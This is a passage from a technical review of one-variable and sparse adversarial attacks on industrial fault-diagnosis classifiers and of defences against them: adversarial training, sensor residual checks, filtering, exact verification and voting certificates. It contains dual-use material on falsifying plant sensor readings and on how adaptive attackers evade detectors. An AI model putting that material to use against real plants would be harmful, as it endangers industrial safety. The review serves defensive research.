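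Attack data from SWaT, a water treatment testbed, show the same spread. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) describes a scenario in which falsifying one level reading affects a valve, a pump and a flow measurement, so the attack involves four variables. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) showed that adding errors to the measurements in a simulation of Tennessee Eastman under feedback control can drive the plant into an unsafe state.

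The change stays in one variable if the attacker alters only the classifier's copy of the reading, because the controller still receives the true value and the plant runs as before. The experiments of Zhuo and colleagues represent this case, since they edited recorded samples and no plant could respond to the edits. Their scenario of an offset on a physical sensor is different, unless that sensor is used only for monitoring. Altering only the classifier's copy also leaves two versions of the reading in the plant's computers, which an engineer could compare.

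The attacker's motive depends on which data they can alter. Someone who can deceive the controller can do damage without fooling the classifier; CSET warns that fake sensor readings can make a plant adjust itself in harmful ways. Someone who can alter only the classifier's copy of the readings can mislead operators, for instance by hiding a real fault, but can't directly affect the process unless the classifier's output feeds back into control. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is* (2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey in which 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among AI systems already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26%. The survey covers industrial AI in general, so the share of fault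 classifiers with that ability may be quite different.

### Tampering with a real motor

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues tested physical tampering on a 7.5 kW ventilator motor at a fibre factory in Greece. They made five changes to the equipment during scheduled production stops, then recorded how four networks labelled the data. The possible labels were normal operation and three faults, and none of the networks had been trained on data from the altered equipment. The table shows the results for ResNet50-1D, the most accurate of the four.

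| Change | Most frequent label | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved by about 5 mm and turned by about 15° | Normal | 50.4% |
| Bolt at the motor's base loosened | Support cracking | 66.9% |
| New bearing fitted to a worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Magnet attached to the impeller | Impeller unbalancing | 89.3% |

They propose the Mean Confusion Impact Index (MCII), the average of the largest share in each row, to summarise such results. It is 67.3% for this network and higher for the other three. They interpret a high value as a sign that attacks confidently mislead the model, but the index doesn't measure whether the label makes sense. A magnet on an impeller does unbalance it, so the 89.3% in the last row is arguably a correct diagnosis. A network that always output "normal" would have an MCII of 100%.

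Only the displaced sensor resembles a one-sensor attack, since the other four changes affected the machine itself. With the sensor displaced, the classifier predicted a fault in about half of cases, mostly support cracking, although only the sensor's position had changed. This shows that tampering with one real sensor can mislead a fault classifier. But the displacement could affect several features at once, and the researchers did not search for a position that would produce a particular label, because they wanted to imitate common maintenance errors. The study also covers only one motor, and repeating the changes many times would have disrupted production.

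### What attackers have done in plants

There appears to be no public record of a single-variable attack on a neural network in a working plant. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026) counts 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. It describes five cases aimed at control systems, none of which targeted a neural network: ransomware at a water plant in North Dakota, a failed attack on a Swedish power plant, false radio alarms that stopped four trains in Taiwan, wrong fuel levels on tank gauge displays at US petrol stations, and altered equipment settings at Polish waterworks.

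The petrol station case comes closest, because the attackers falsified a measurement that people relied on. They deceived the operators directly, though, and US officials reported no physical damage. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other US agencies, describes more serious cases in which attackers changed the programs of industrial controllers and manipulated the data on operators' screens. They also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter unsafe conditions without warning. An intruder with that much control has little reason to search for one sensor value that fools a classifier.

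Attackers also often lack the process knowledge they need. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* describes an intruder who destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food plant by overriding its valves. By contrast, it reports, the makers of malware aimed at water plants never finished the part meant to cause damage. The article suggests that AI models could supply the missing knowledge. In one intrusion at a Mexican water utility, a language model identified an industrial gateway as a valuable target, but the attempt to get into it failed. Choosing which of 52 readings to falsify, and by how much, would require far more knowledge of the process than identifying a gateway.

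The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that no attack of this kind has happened, because operators might mistake a successful one for an ordinary misdiagnosis, especially if their classifier is often wrong.

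## Defence by adversarial training

Engineers can also use adversarial training to try to make the classifier itself harder to fool. They alter training samples with an attack, keep the correct labels and train the network on the results, so that it learns to correctly label the kind of samples an attacker would make.

### A worst-case loss

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss of each training sample with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within a budget S. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the problem for N samples in this form:

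min_θ (1/N) Σᵢ max_{δᵢ ∈ S} L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

For each batch of samples, an attack searches for the changes δ that raise the loss most, and a training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered samples. The attack rarely finds the true maximum, so training with a weak attack produces a network that resists only weak attacks.

The attack budget used in training determines which changes the network learns to resist. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights (4, 1, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1.5), and both have a margin of 0.4 on the same sample. If every variable may move by δ, the margin falls by δ times the sum of the weights. That sum is 5.5 for both, so training against such changes does not favour either classifier. If only one variable may move, the margin falls by δ times the largest weight. An attacker then needs a change of 0.1 to remove the first classifier's margin and 0.2 to remove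 the second's, so training against single-variable changes favours the second.

The size of the budget also matters. Suppose two faults differ in only one variable, which is 0.4 for fault A and 0.6 for fault B. With a budget of 0.15, altered samples of A can reach 0.55 and those of B can reach 0.45. Samples of either fault can then take the same values between 0.45 and 0.55, where no classifier can label both faults correctly. Pozdnyakov and colleagues, who let every variable move by up to ε, note that a large ε makes diagnosis significantly worse, while a small one doesn't protect enough.

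### Shifting half of the variables

Zhuo and colleagues designed a form of adversarial training to resist the one-variable attack without losing accuracy on unaltered data. FGSM training shifts every variable, whereas their method shifts only variables with a high gradient:

1. During training, compute the gradient of the loss for each variable and average it over the samples of each fault. This gives a table with 22 × 52 = 1,144 entries for Tennessee Eastman and 7 × 27 = 189 for Steel Plates.
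2. Rank all the entries together and keep the top K, which was 50% in the tests.
3. In each training sample, shift the variables that have a top-K entry for that sample's fault, using the sign of the gradient to choose the direction that raises the loss.
4. Add the altered samples to the training data with the labels of the originals.

As a formula, the altered value of variable i in a sample of fault y is

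x′ᵢ = xᵢ + δ · M(y, i) · sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

where M(y, i) is 1 for a top-K entry and 0 otherwise. With K at 100%, this is FGSM training. The description of the method does not give the size of the shift, δ.

On average, the method shifts 26 of the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables, but the number can vary widely between faults because the ranking covers the whole table. The small example below uses invented gradients.

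| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult fault | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Easy fault | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The top half consists of the three entries for the difficult fault, so training would include no altered samples of the easy fault. Zhuo and colleagues consider this kind of selection an advantage, arguing that shifting variables the network already handles confidently lowers accuracy, while shifting difficult ones makes its boundaries clearer.

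The method needs a model that learns in repeated steps, as a deep network does. Zhuo and colleagues therefore did not apply it to two of their three classifiers, k-nearest neighbours and the support vector machine.

### Accuracy and success rates

Zhuo and colleagues ran the one-variable attack against three versions of the deep network: one trained ordinarily, one with FGSM training and one with their own method. Their method lowered the attack's success rate on both datasets, but at larger distortions it protected the network less well than FGSM training did. They plotted the success rates without stating the values, so a reader can't calculate robust accuracy.

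They do report the differences in accuracy on unaltered test data. The table also gives these differences as numbers of test samples, calculated by treating the reported percentages as percentage points.

| Their method compared with | Tennessee Eastman | Steel Plates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | +0.63% (about 21 samples) | +0.16% (about 1 sample) |
| FGSM training | +2.27% (about 75 samples) | +1.76% (about 10 samples) |

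The article reports no repeated training runs or error bars for these figures, but we can roughly estimate how much chance could contribute. Suppose that only one of two networks is right on 10% of the test samples. If neither network is really better, each of those samples is like a coin toss, and one network will typically lead by about the square root of the number of those samples, which is about 18 samples on Tennessee Eastman and 8 on Steel Plates.

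By this estimate, chance could easily produce the small gains over ordinary training and the lead over FGSM training on Steel Plates. The lead of 75 samples on Tennessee Eastman is less likely to be due to chance, though retraining from different starting values would add more variation. The results are reasonable evidence that the method reduces accuracy less than FGSM training does on one dataset, but only weak evidence that it makes a network more accurate than ordinary training does.

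In their abstract, Zhuo and colleagues write that the method "efficiently defends against an OVA" and improves accuracy. It is better than no defence, but the older and simpler FGSM training protects better against large changes. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and describe a small loss of robustness in exchange for higher accuracy.

Trading robustness for accuracy is worthwhile only if attacks are rare or the loss of robustness is very small. The reported differences imply that their network is about 76.4% accurate on Tennessee Eastman and the FGSM-trained one 74.2%. If the attack succeeded on 40% of the FGSM-trained network's correct predictions, that network's robust accuracy would be about 44.5%. Their network would fall below this if the attack succeeded on more than 41.8% of its correct predictions, so a success rate less than two percentage points higher would be enough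 to cancel its lead in accuracy.

### Many small shifts and one large one

Zhuo and colleagues argue that because the attacker changes only one variable, shifting fewer variables during training does not reduce robustness. Their comparison with FGSM training contradicts this at larger distortions.

Suppose the classifier still labels a sample correctly when every variable in a set T moves by δ in the worst direction. The sample's margin must then be greater than δ times the sum of the absolute weights in T. To change the label by moving variable i alone, the attacker has to move it by more than

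r = δ · Σⱼ∈T |wⱼ| / |wᵢ|

If δ is 0.01 and all the weights are equal, r is 0.26 when T contains 26 variables and 0.52 when it contains all 52, as in FGSM training. Both kinds of training therefore protect against a shift of 0.2 in one variable, but only FGSM training protects against a shift of 0.4. If one weight is much larger than the others, r for that variable is barely more than 0.01 in either case. Training on many small shifts can therefore protect against one larger shift, but the protection depends on how evenly the weights are spread.

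In a linear classifier, leaving low-gradient variables out of adversarial training matters little, because an attacker would have to move them furthest to change the label. In a neural network, gradients are a poor guide to the effect of large changes, so a variable with a low gradient can still change the label when it moves far. Training may never perturb such a variable, but an attacker who can move it across its whole range will find the weakness.

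Averaging can also hide weaknesses. If a variable has a gradient of 10 on 5% of a fault's samples and 0.1 on the rest, its average is about 0.6. It then ranks below a variable with a gradient of 1 on every sample, even though it is the better target on some of them. Zhuo and colleagues do not report how often attacks on each variable still succeed against the defended network. Such a count would show whether the remaining attacks use the variables that training left alone.

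### Training against sparse attacks on images

Image researchers have trained networks against attacks with an l0 budget. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes such training with PGD₀, a version of PGD that limits the number of altered pixels. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone failed against l0 attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs.

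Zhong and Liu had more success with a stronger attack, Sparse-PGD, which represents the change as a product, δ = p ⊙ m. Here p holds a possible change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 for the pixels to alter and 0 for the others. Gradient steps can adjust p directly, but the mask cannot change gradually, so the attack uses gradient steps to adjust a continuous score for each pixel and selects the pixels with the highest scores.

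Training used 20 steps of this attack for each batch and took two forms, sAT and sTRADES. sAT minimises the loss on the altered images. sTRADES minimises the loss on the original images plus a penalty when the outputs for the original and altered versions differ.

The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels. They counted an image as correctly labelled only if it withstood two versions of Sparse-PGD and the random search of Croce and colleagues.

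| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against l-infinity attacks, four networks | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% |
| Against l2 attacks, four networks | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% |
| Against l1 attacks, two networks | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% |
| Against l0 attacks with PGD₀, two networks | 77.5–90.0% | 2.4–4.5% |
| Against l0 attacks with sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
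| Against l0 attacks with sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |

The networks differ in size and training details, so small gaps mean little. But the large gaps show that both the budget and the strength of the training attack matter. Networks trained with PGD₀ did worse than those trained against l1 attacks, even though PGD₀ had the right kind of budget. The l1 result also fits the linear case, where an attacker with an l1 budget can do no better than put all of it into one variable.

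Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but not on every dataset. On 500 larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, sAT raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 86.2% and robust accuracy from 0.0% to 61.2%. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%, while robust accuracy rose from 0.3% to 85.4%. A defence that preserves accuracy is therefore plausible, but the gains on industrial data are too small to confirm one.

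### Why this training is unstable

Training is slow with twenty attack steps per batch, but it can fail with only one. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that the robust accuracy of sAT fell from 36.2% to 0.0% with one step. The cause was catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. One such network correctly labelled 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack.

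The one-step attack failed mainly because it chose the wrong pixels. Scaling down its changes didn't make the attack strong, since accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Correcting the size of the change, which works for l2 and l-infinity training, therefore helps little here.

Training is also unstable because the worst change can jump from one variable to another. Suppose the worst one-variable change to a plant sample raises variable 17 by 0.5. After a tiny parameter update, raising variable 48 by 0.5 may become slightly worse. The next training step then uses a very different sample and may undo some of the previous step's progress. Zhong and colleagues proved that the possible jump in the training gradient grows with the distance between the old and new worst changes. They also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the parameters, and found it stronger than in l1, l2 or l-infinity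 training even when the attacker could alter only one pixel.

To smooth the loss, they combined two techniques. Soft labels replace a label of 100% for one class with probabilities based partly on the network's earlier predictions. A trade-off loss mixes the loss on original and altered samples:

(1 − α) · L(θ, x, y) + α · max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y)

With one-step training, the trade-off loss alone gave a robust accuracy of only 2.6%, while a method based on soft labels gave 29.3%. Combining both with random noise raised robust accuracy to 63.0% after 50 minutes of training. The best 20-step version reached 65.5% but took 5 hours and 22 minutes to train.

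Testing the trained networks is difficult too. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports that Sparse-PGD failed on 75–84% of images against networks trained with sAT and sTRADES, while random search failed on only 35–61%. The gradients had become misleading, so the pixels they ranked highest tended to be poor choices to attack. A test using only gradients would therefore greatly overstate the strength of the defence. Zhuo and colleagues' tests avoid this problem because the one-variable search uses no gradients, but their training is still subject to it because it chooses variables by gradient.

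### Sensor data

No one appears to have published a test of l0 adversarial training on sensor data. The method of Zhuo and colleagues comes closest, although its training samples usually contain many altered variables. *Projected Gradient Descent Adversarial Attack and Its Defense* describes adversarial training of a network that diagnoses rolling bearings, but the attack it defends against, PGD, can alter the whole signal. Theory offers little guidance on what accuracy to expect. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ₀-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves a limit on the gap between training and test performance that holds for any distribution of data, but only for binary classifiers.

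Results on images also suggest that the perturbations used in training must match the attack's pattern. When Zhong and Liu let the attacker alter one 5-by-5 patch, a network trained with altered pixels scattered across the image had a robust accuracy of 26.7%, compared with 55.9% for one trained with altered patches. A fault classifier that reads time windows might likewise learn to resist one false reading but not a sensor that gives false readings throughout the window.

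When each sample covers a single moment, the training procedure can avoid choosing the wrong variable by trying them all. Tennessee Eastman has about 7,700 training samples in the version Zhuo and colleagues used. Moving each of the 52 variables up and down by a fixed amount takes 104 evaluations per sample, or about 800,000 for one pass through the data. Sparse-PGD training on CIFAR-10 takes about a million gradient steps per pass, with 50,000 images and 20 steps each, and each step takes more computation than one evaluation. Direct training against one-variable changes therefore looks computationally feasible, though jumps between variables could still make it unstable.

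## Defence by checking inputs and by proof

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular label is safe. Engineers can also check the readings for signs of tampering before relying on the label, or prove that no change to a single variable in a given sample would alter its label.

### Comparing sensors with each other

Plants often measure the same quantity more than once, either directly or through a physical law. Suppose a stream of 100 m³ an hour splits into streams of 60 and 40, and each of the three has a flow meter. While the flow is steady, the first reading minus the other two should be close to zero. Engineers call this difference a residual:

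r = F₁ − F₂ − F₃

If the meters' random errors are independent and have standard deviations of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 m³ an hour, the standard deviation of the residual is

√(1² + 0.6² + 0.4²) = √1.52 ≈ 1.23

An attacker who adds 10 to the first reading moves the residual to about 10, which is 8 standard deviations from zero. Random error would almost never produce a residual that large. If the flow ranges from 50 to 150 in the classifier's data, adding 10 shifts the scaled reading by 0.1, the most that a 10% distortion allows. The check works even if a controller responds to the false reading by reducing the true flow, because the other two meters then show the reduction.

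One equation shows that a reading is wrong but not which one. Extra sensors can identify the wrong one. If three thermometers in the same place read 120.4, 120.5 and 125.0 °C, their median is 120.5 °C, and it stays between 120.4 and 120.5 °C whatever value the attacker gives the third. Engineers who give the classifier the median keep the false reading out of its input as well as detecting it.

Small offsets are harder to detect. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 3.7 m³ an hour, goes off by chance on about 0.27% of samples, which is about four times a day at one sample a minute. It would detect an offset of 2 on only about 8% of samples. Averaging 25 successive residuals cuts the standard deviation to 0.25 and makes a constant offset of 2 easy to detect, but it also dilutes a false reading that lasts only one sample.

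Meter drift allows larger attacks to go undetected. If each meter can drift by 2% between calibrations, the residual can reach 2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 4 without any attack. To avoid constant false alarms, engineers would have to raise the limit from 3.7 to 7.7, and an offset of 5 would then usually pass the check.

Some readings can't be checked against others, such as a composition measured by a single analyser that no equation ties closely to the other instruments. In the Steel Plates dataset, software can recompute the logarithm of a defect's area and compare it with the recorded value, which would expose almost any change to either feature alone, but there is no second measurement of the plate's thickness to compare with the first. Any such check must use the same copy of the data as the classifier, or it will miss an attacker who alters only the classifier's copy.

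Invariants are relations that always hold in normal operation, such as a certain pump being on whenever a tank's level is above a certain mark. In *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yoong, Palleti and colleagues (2020) derived invariants for the SWaT water treatment testbed from its design requirements rather than from logged data alone, because logs can lack rare normal behaviour. They broke eight general requirements down into 44 specific ones and trained decision trees to check two of the resulting invariants. These checkers detected some attacks, both in recorded data and on the testbed, without false alarms. SWaT has 68 sensors and actuators, so two invariants leave much of it unchecked.

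### Filtering and detecting altered pixels

Neighbouring pixels in an image provide some of the redundancy that extra sensors provide in a plant. A 3-by-3 median filter replaces each pixel with the median, or middle value, of the nine-pixel block centred on it. If the nine values are the whole numbers from 98 to 106, the median is 102. An attacker who changes the 102 to 255 raises the median only to 103.

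The filter is weaker at edges. If five of the nine pixels have the value 40 and four have the value 200, the median is 40, but changing one of the 40s to 200 raises the median to 200. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the filter, would look for such places. Filtering can also remove the defects an inspection camera is meant to find. A scratch one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a window, so the filter erases it.

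A similar filter on sensor data could take the median of three successive readings. It would remove a single false reading but not a constant offset.

A detector can compare the network's predictions before and after filtering an image and raise an alarm if they differ. *Consensus Adversarial Defense Method Based on Augmented Examples*, by Ding, Cheng and colleagues, describes this approach, known as feature squeezing, and proposes one that uses more copies of the image. The proposed method lists the intensities in each colour channel in order, divides the list into blocks and swaps neighbouring blocks. Different block sizes give different versions of each channel, which the method combines into a set of altered images. If enough of these images receive the same label, the method accepts that label; otherwise it reports an attack.

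The defence succeeded against 80.3% of white-box attacks, averaged over three public image datasets. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 98.0% on handwritten digits, 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and 66.1% on ImageNet. Ding and colleagues designed it for industrial vision but did not report these rates on industrial images. Of the five attacks they list for their tests, only the saliency-map attack aims to change few pixels, so the average is weak evidence of how well the defence works against one-pixel attacks.

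*DeSVig* (Li, Ota and colleagues, 2020) checks an input against its predicted label. A generative network produces a typical image for that label, and the software reduces this image and the input to 64-bit summaries and compares them. If a classifier has labelled a capacitor as an inductor, the generated image of an inductor should not match the input. In principle, this could expose a one-pixel attack without finding the altered pixel, provided that the two classes look different.

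Li and colleagues compared several defences on handwritten digits. The table shows accuracy under two attacks that can change every pixel, DeepFool and FGSM with a random first step.

| Defence | Randomised FGSM | DeepFool | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 49.0% | 60 ms |
| Adversarial training | 49.8% | 85.9% | 70 ms |
| Feature squeezing | 91.1% | 96.7% | 120 ms |
| DeSVig | 97.9% | 96.0% | 62 ms |

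Both attacks compute their changes using only the classifier and do not try to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker would try to fool the classifier and evade the detector together. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks to defeat, at least in part, seven of nine recent defences that had looked promising in their original tests.

A detector built for one-pixel attacks could flag any pixel that differs sharply from the median of its neighbours. The attacks of Su and colleagues changed colours by more than 120 levels on average, so many of their pixels would stand out against a smooth background. But an attacker using differential evolution can easily account for such a detector by giving any candidate it flags the worst possible fitness. The search then shifts towards smaller changes or pixels in busy parts of the image. A detector's detection rate on ordinary one-pixel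 attacks is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who knows about it.

### How long a defence may take

Li and colleagues put the longest acceptable delay at 5 milliseconds for real-time industrial applications and about 1 millisecond for remote control by touch over 5G. Every defence in their table exceeds these limits, but the undefended classifier alone took 60 milliseconds. DeSVig added only 2 milliseconds, so it might be quick enough on faster hardware.

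Many fault classifiers have far more time for checks. The motor in the Greek factory produced one sample a minute, so a check that takes several seconds would finish before the next sample. A filter that waits for later readings adds a delay that a faster computer can't remove. If the median of three readings includes one from after the sample, the label arrives a minute late.

### Checking every value of one variable

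Trying many values of a variable can reveal an adversarial example but can't prove that none exists between the values tried. An exact check is possible for many networks because their hidden units use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), whose graph consists of two straight pieces. When only one variable changes, the graph of the network's output is also a chain of straight pieces.

Suppose a network with one hidden unit gives the correct label a lead, or margin, over its only rival of

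m(t) = 0.3 − 0.5 · max(0, t − 0.2)

Here t is the attacked variable, which starts at 0.1 and can take any value from 0 to 1. The unit switches on at t = 0.2, so there are two pieces. The margin stays at 0.3 up to that point and then falls in a straight line to −0.1 at t = 1. It reaches zero at

t = 0.2 + 0.3/0.5 = 0.8

The label therefore stays correct for every value below 0.8, and the attacker has to raise the variable by more than 0.7 to change it. If ties go to the correct label, a search that tries shifts of 0.7 and then 0.8 would report 0.8 as the smallest successful change. A gradient attack would do worse because the gradient of the margin is zero at the starting point.

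Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, extend this calculation to networks with many layers:

1. Follow the line through the first layer and split it wherever a unit switches on or off.
2. Pass each piece to the next layer, where it is still straight, and split it again in the same way.
3. After the last layer, compare the scores at the ends of each piece.

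Comparing the ends is enough because the lead over each rival changes at a constant rate along a piece, so it is smallest at one end. With l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to dˡ, which is on the order of a million for three layers of 100 units. In practice, most units stay either on or off along the whole line, and the method often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

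Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the exact method on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Along one line, the method found a stretch where the advice changed from "weak left" to "strong left" and back again. Sampling the same line had missed this stretch.

A Tennessee Eastman sample needs 52 such checks, one for each variable. If all 52 lines keep the same label from 0 to 1, no one-variable attack can succeed on that sample. Zhuo and colleagues attacked about 2,500 samples classified by their deep network, so there are about 130,000 lines to check. At one second per line, this would take about 36 hours on one computer. If their network uses only piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, the checks would give the exact smallest change that alters the label of each sample, replacing the 28 sizes they tried.

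The check is also useful on readings that an attacker may already have altered. The true sample differs from the received one in one variable, so it lies on one of the lines through the received sample. If the label is constant along all of these lines, the classifier gives the true sample the same label. That label may still be wrong, because the classifier may misclassify the true sample.

For time windows, the number of lines depends on what the attacker can change. The windows used by Pozdnyakov and colleagues hold 1,664 values, so checking each reading separately takes 1,664 lines. A constant offset on one sensor changes all 32 of its readings by the same amount, which also moves the sample along a line, so covering all 52 sensors takes 52 lines. An attacker who can change the 32 readings independently isn't limited to a line. The exact method also doesn't work for standard gated recurrent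 units, because their functions are curved.

### Proofs for several variables

Checking becomes much harder when an attacker can change several variables together. Most verifiers, the programs that search for proofs of robustness, enclose all the permitted changes in a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and calculate a lower bound on the margin across it. The simplest region is a box, but if any variable may take any value, the smallest box is the entire input space, and no useful classifier gives every input the same label.

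Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, derived the smallest convex region that contains all changes to at most t variables. By their formula, the box is about 8 × 10⁶⁷ times as large as this region for t = 1 and 52 variables. They also showed how a verifier can find the lowest value of a linear function within the region. It calculates how far changing each variable could lower the function, then subtracts the sum of the t largest reductions from the function's original value. In the linear example with weights 4, 1 and 0.5, if each variable can fall by at most 0.1, the possible reductions are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. Changing one variable can therefore lower the score by up to 0.4, and changing two can lower it by up to 0.5.

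Verifiers also save work by checking overlapping groups of inputs. Four sensors A, B, C and D form six pairs, but three proofs, for the groups ABC, ABD and ACD, cover all six. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, a verifier based on this idea. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

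*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that tests a sample of the possible ways to split the problem before choosing one. When the attacker could change five pixels, it verified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% on convolutional networks, in 151 seconds. The best earlier verifier reached 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. These percentages are of candidate cases, not all images, so they don't measure the networks' robust accuracy.

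Plant samples should be easier because they have fewer variables. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28-by-28 image but only about 2.6 million ways to choose five variables from 52.

### Voting over separate groups of variables

Verifiers test an existing network, but engineers can instead build a classifier that is easier to certify. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the variables into non-overlapping groups and train a separate model on each group. The models then vote on the label.

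For example, 52 variables could form 13 groups of four. Suppose eight models vote for fault A, four for fault B and one for normal operation. A false reading affects only one model, so at worst the vote becomes 7 to 5 and fault A still wins. Each changed vote can reduce the lead by at most two, so if the lead is above 2, one false variable cannot change the label, whatever its value. Two false variables could make the vote 6 to 6, and the label would then depend on the tie-breaking rule.

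Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading labels. The model that voted for normal operation would then help decide between faults A and B. On CIFAR-10, the second round raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13. This is the largest number of false variables for which the method still guarantees the correct label on at least half of the test samples.

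Voting suits sensors that supply several inputs. If one group contains all 32 readings from a sensor, an attacker who controls them all can still change only one vote. Engineers could likewise put the five features from the motor's vibration and temperature device in the same group. The guarantee also holds if the attacker falsified the same sensor in the training data, because those readings affect only one model.

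### Voting over random selections

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use a single network that repeatedly classifies the same sample with most of its variables hidden. Each time, the method keeps k of the d variables at random, and the most frequent label wins. If the attacker changes ρ variables, the share of votes for any label changes by at most

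Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The fraction is the probability that a random selection avoids all the false variables, in which case the network's answer can't change. For one false variable, Δ is simply k/d. If the method keeps 13 of 52 plant variables, Δ is 25%, so a label with more than 75% of the votes is safe because it would still have a majority. For two false variables, the label needs more than about 94%.

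The network has to distinguish a hidden variable from one whose value is 0. Levine and Feizi therefore encode each value s as two numbers, s and 1 − s, and a hidden variable as two zeros. There are too many possible selections to try them all, so they used 10,000 random ones for each prediction. Their certificates therefore hold with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

Hiding more variables makes Δ smaller but leaves the network with less information. On handwritten digits, keeping 45 of 784 pixels gave 96.7% accuracy and a median certificate of 8 pixels. On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of 1,024 pixels gave 78.3% accuracy and a median certificate of 7 pixels. Keeping 150 raised accuracy to 85.2% but reduced the median certificate to 4 pixels. The same type of network without this defence was 93.0% accurate.

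*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) improves the bound for this method. Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the improved version with their own voting method. The table shows each method at the settings that gave its best median certificate.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Median certificate | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random selections | 64.7% | 10 pixels | 5.4 s |
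| | Separate groups | 62.4% | 13 pixels | 7.3 ms |
| Weather | Random selections | 75.2% | 1 variable | 310 ms |
| | Separate groups | 76.1% | 4 variables | 0.1 ms |
| House prices | Random selections | 67.2% | 1 variable | 380 ms |
| | Separate groups | 65.5% | 3 variables | 0.35 ms |

The weather task was to predict a temperature within 3 °C, and the housing task was to predict a price within 15%. When Hammoudeh and Lowd aimed for a median certificate of only one variable, voting over separate groups was much more accurate than the rival method, at 85.3% on the weather data and 84.6% on house prices. Voting used decision trees on these two datasets, while the rival method was restricted to linear models, but voting still did better when they restricted it to linear models too.

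Another method, Box-NN, gave better certificates than Levine and Feizi's original method for most numbers of altered pixels on two image datasets, according to *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024).

### Certificates for fault classifiers

None of these certificate studies reports results on plant measurements. The weather data come closest because they combine different quantities, but several of those quantities may carry much the same information. Plant faults can be more localised. If a fault shows clearly in only three of the 52 variables, at most three of the 13 models can detect it, and the other ten may outvote them. Because each model receives only four variables, it also can't detect a mismatch between sensors in different groups, such as a flow that no longer matches a tank's level.

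Larger groups would give each model more information, but fewer models would vote. With four groups of 13 variables, only a unanimous vote gives a lead above 2. With random selections, keeping half of the variables raises Δ to 50% for one false reading, so even a unanimous vote can't satisfy the simple majority rule.

If a fault changes only one sensor's reading, an attacker can set that reading back to normal. No classifier can then distinguish the fault from normal operation, just as with two faults that differ in only one variable. To protect the diagnosis, the plant needs another sensor that responds to the fault.

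## Why other attacks and algorithms are so little covered

Zhuo and colleagues tested a one-variable evasion attack on three kinds of classifier and two public datasets, counting any wrong label as a success. They compared the attack only with FGSM and PGD, and tested their defence only against the one-variable attack. The study did not examine poisoning, changes to two or three variables, or samples that span a period of time.

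Researchers have studied attacks on industrial models far more widely than this. They have rarely limited the attacker to one variable.

### How much research there is

In *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 studies, 46 of them about attacks on industrial AI models. Of these 46, 15 concern poisoning, 20 concern evasion, and 11 concern extraction, in which the attacker copies a model or works out which data its owners trained it on.

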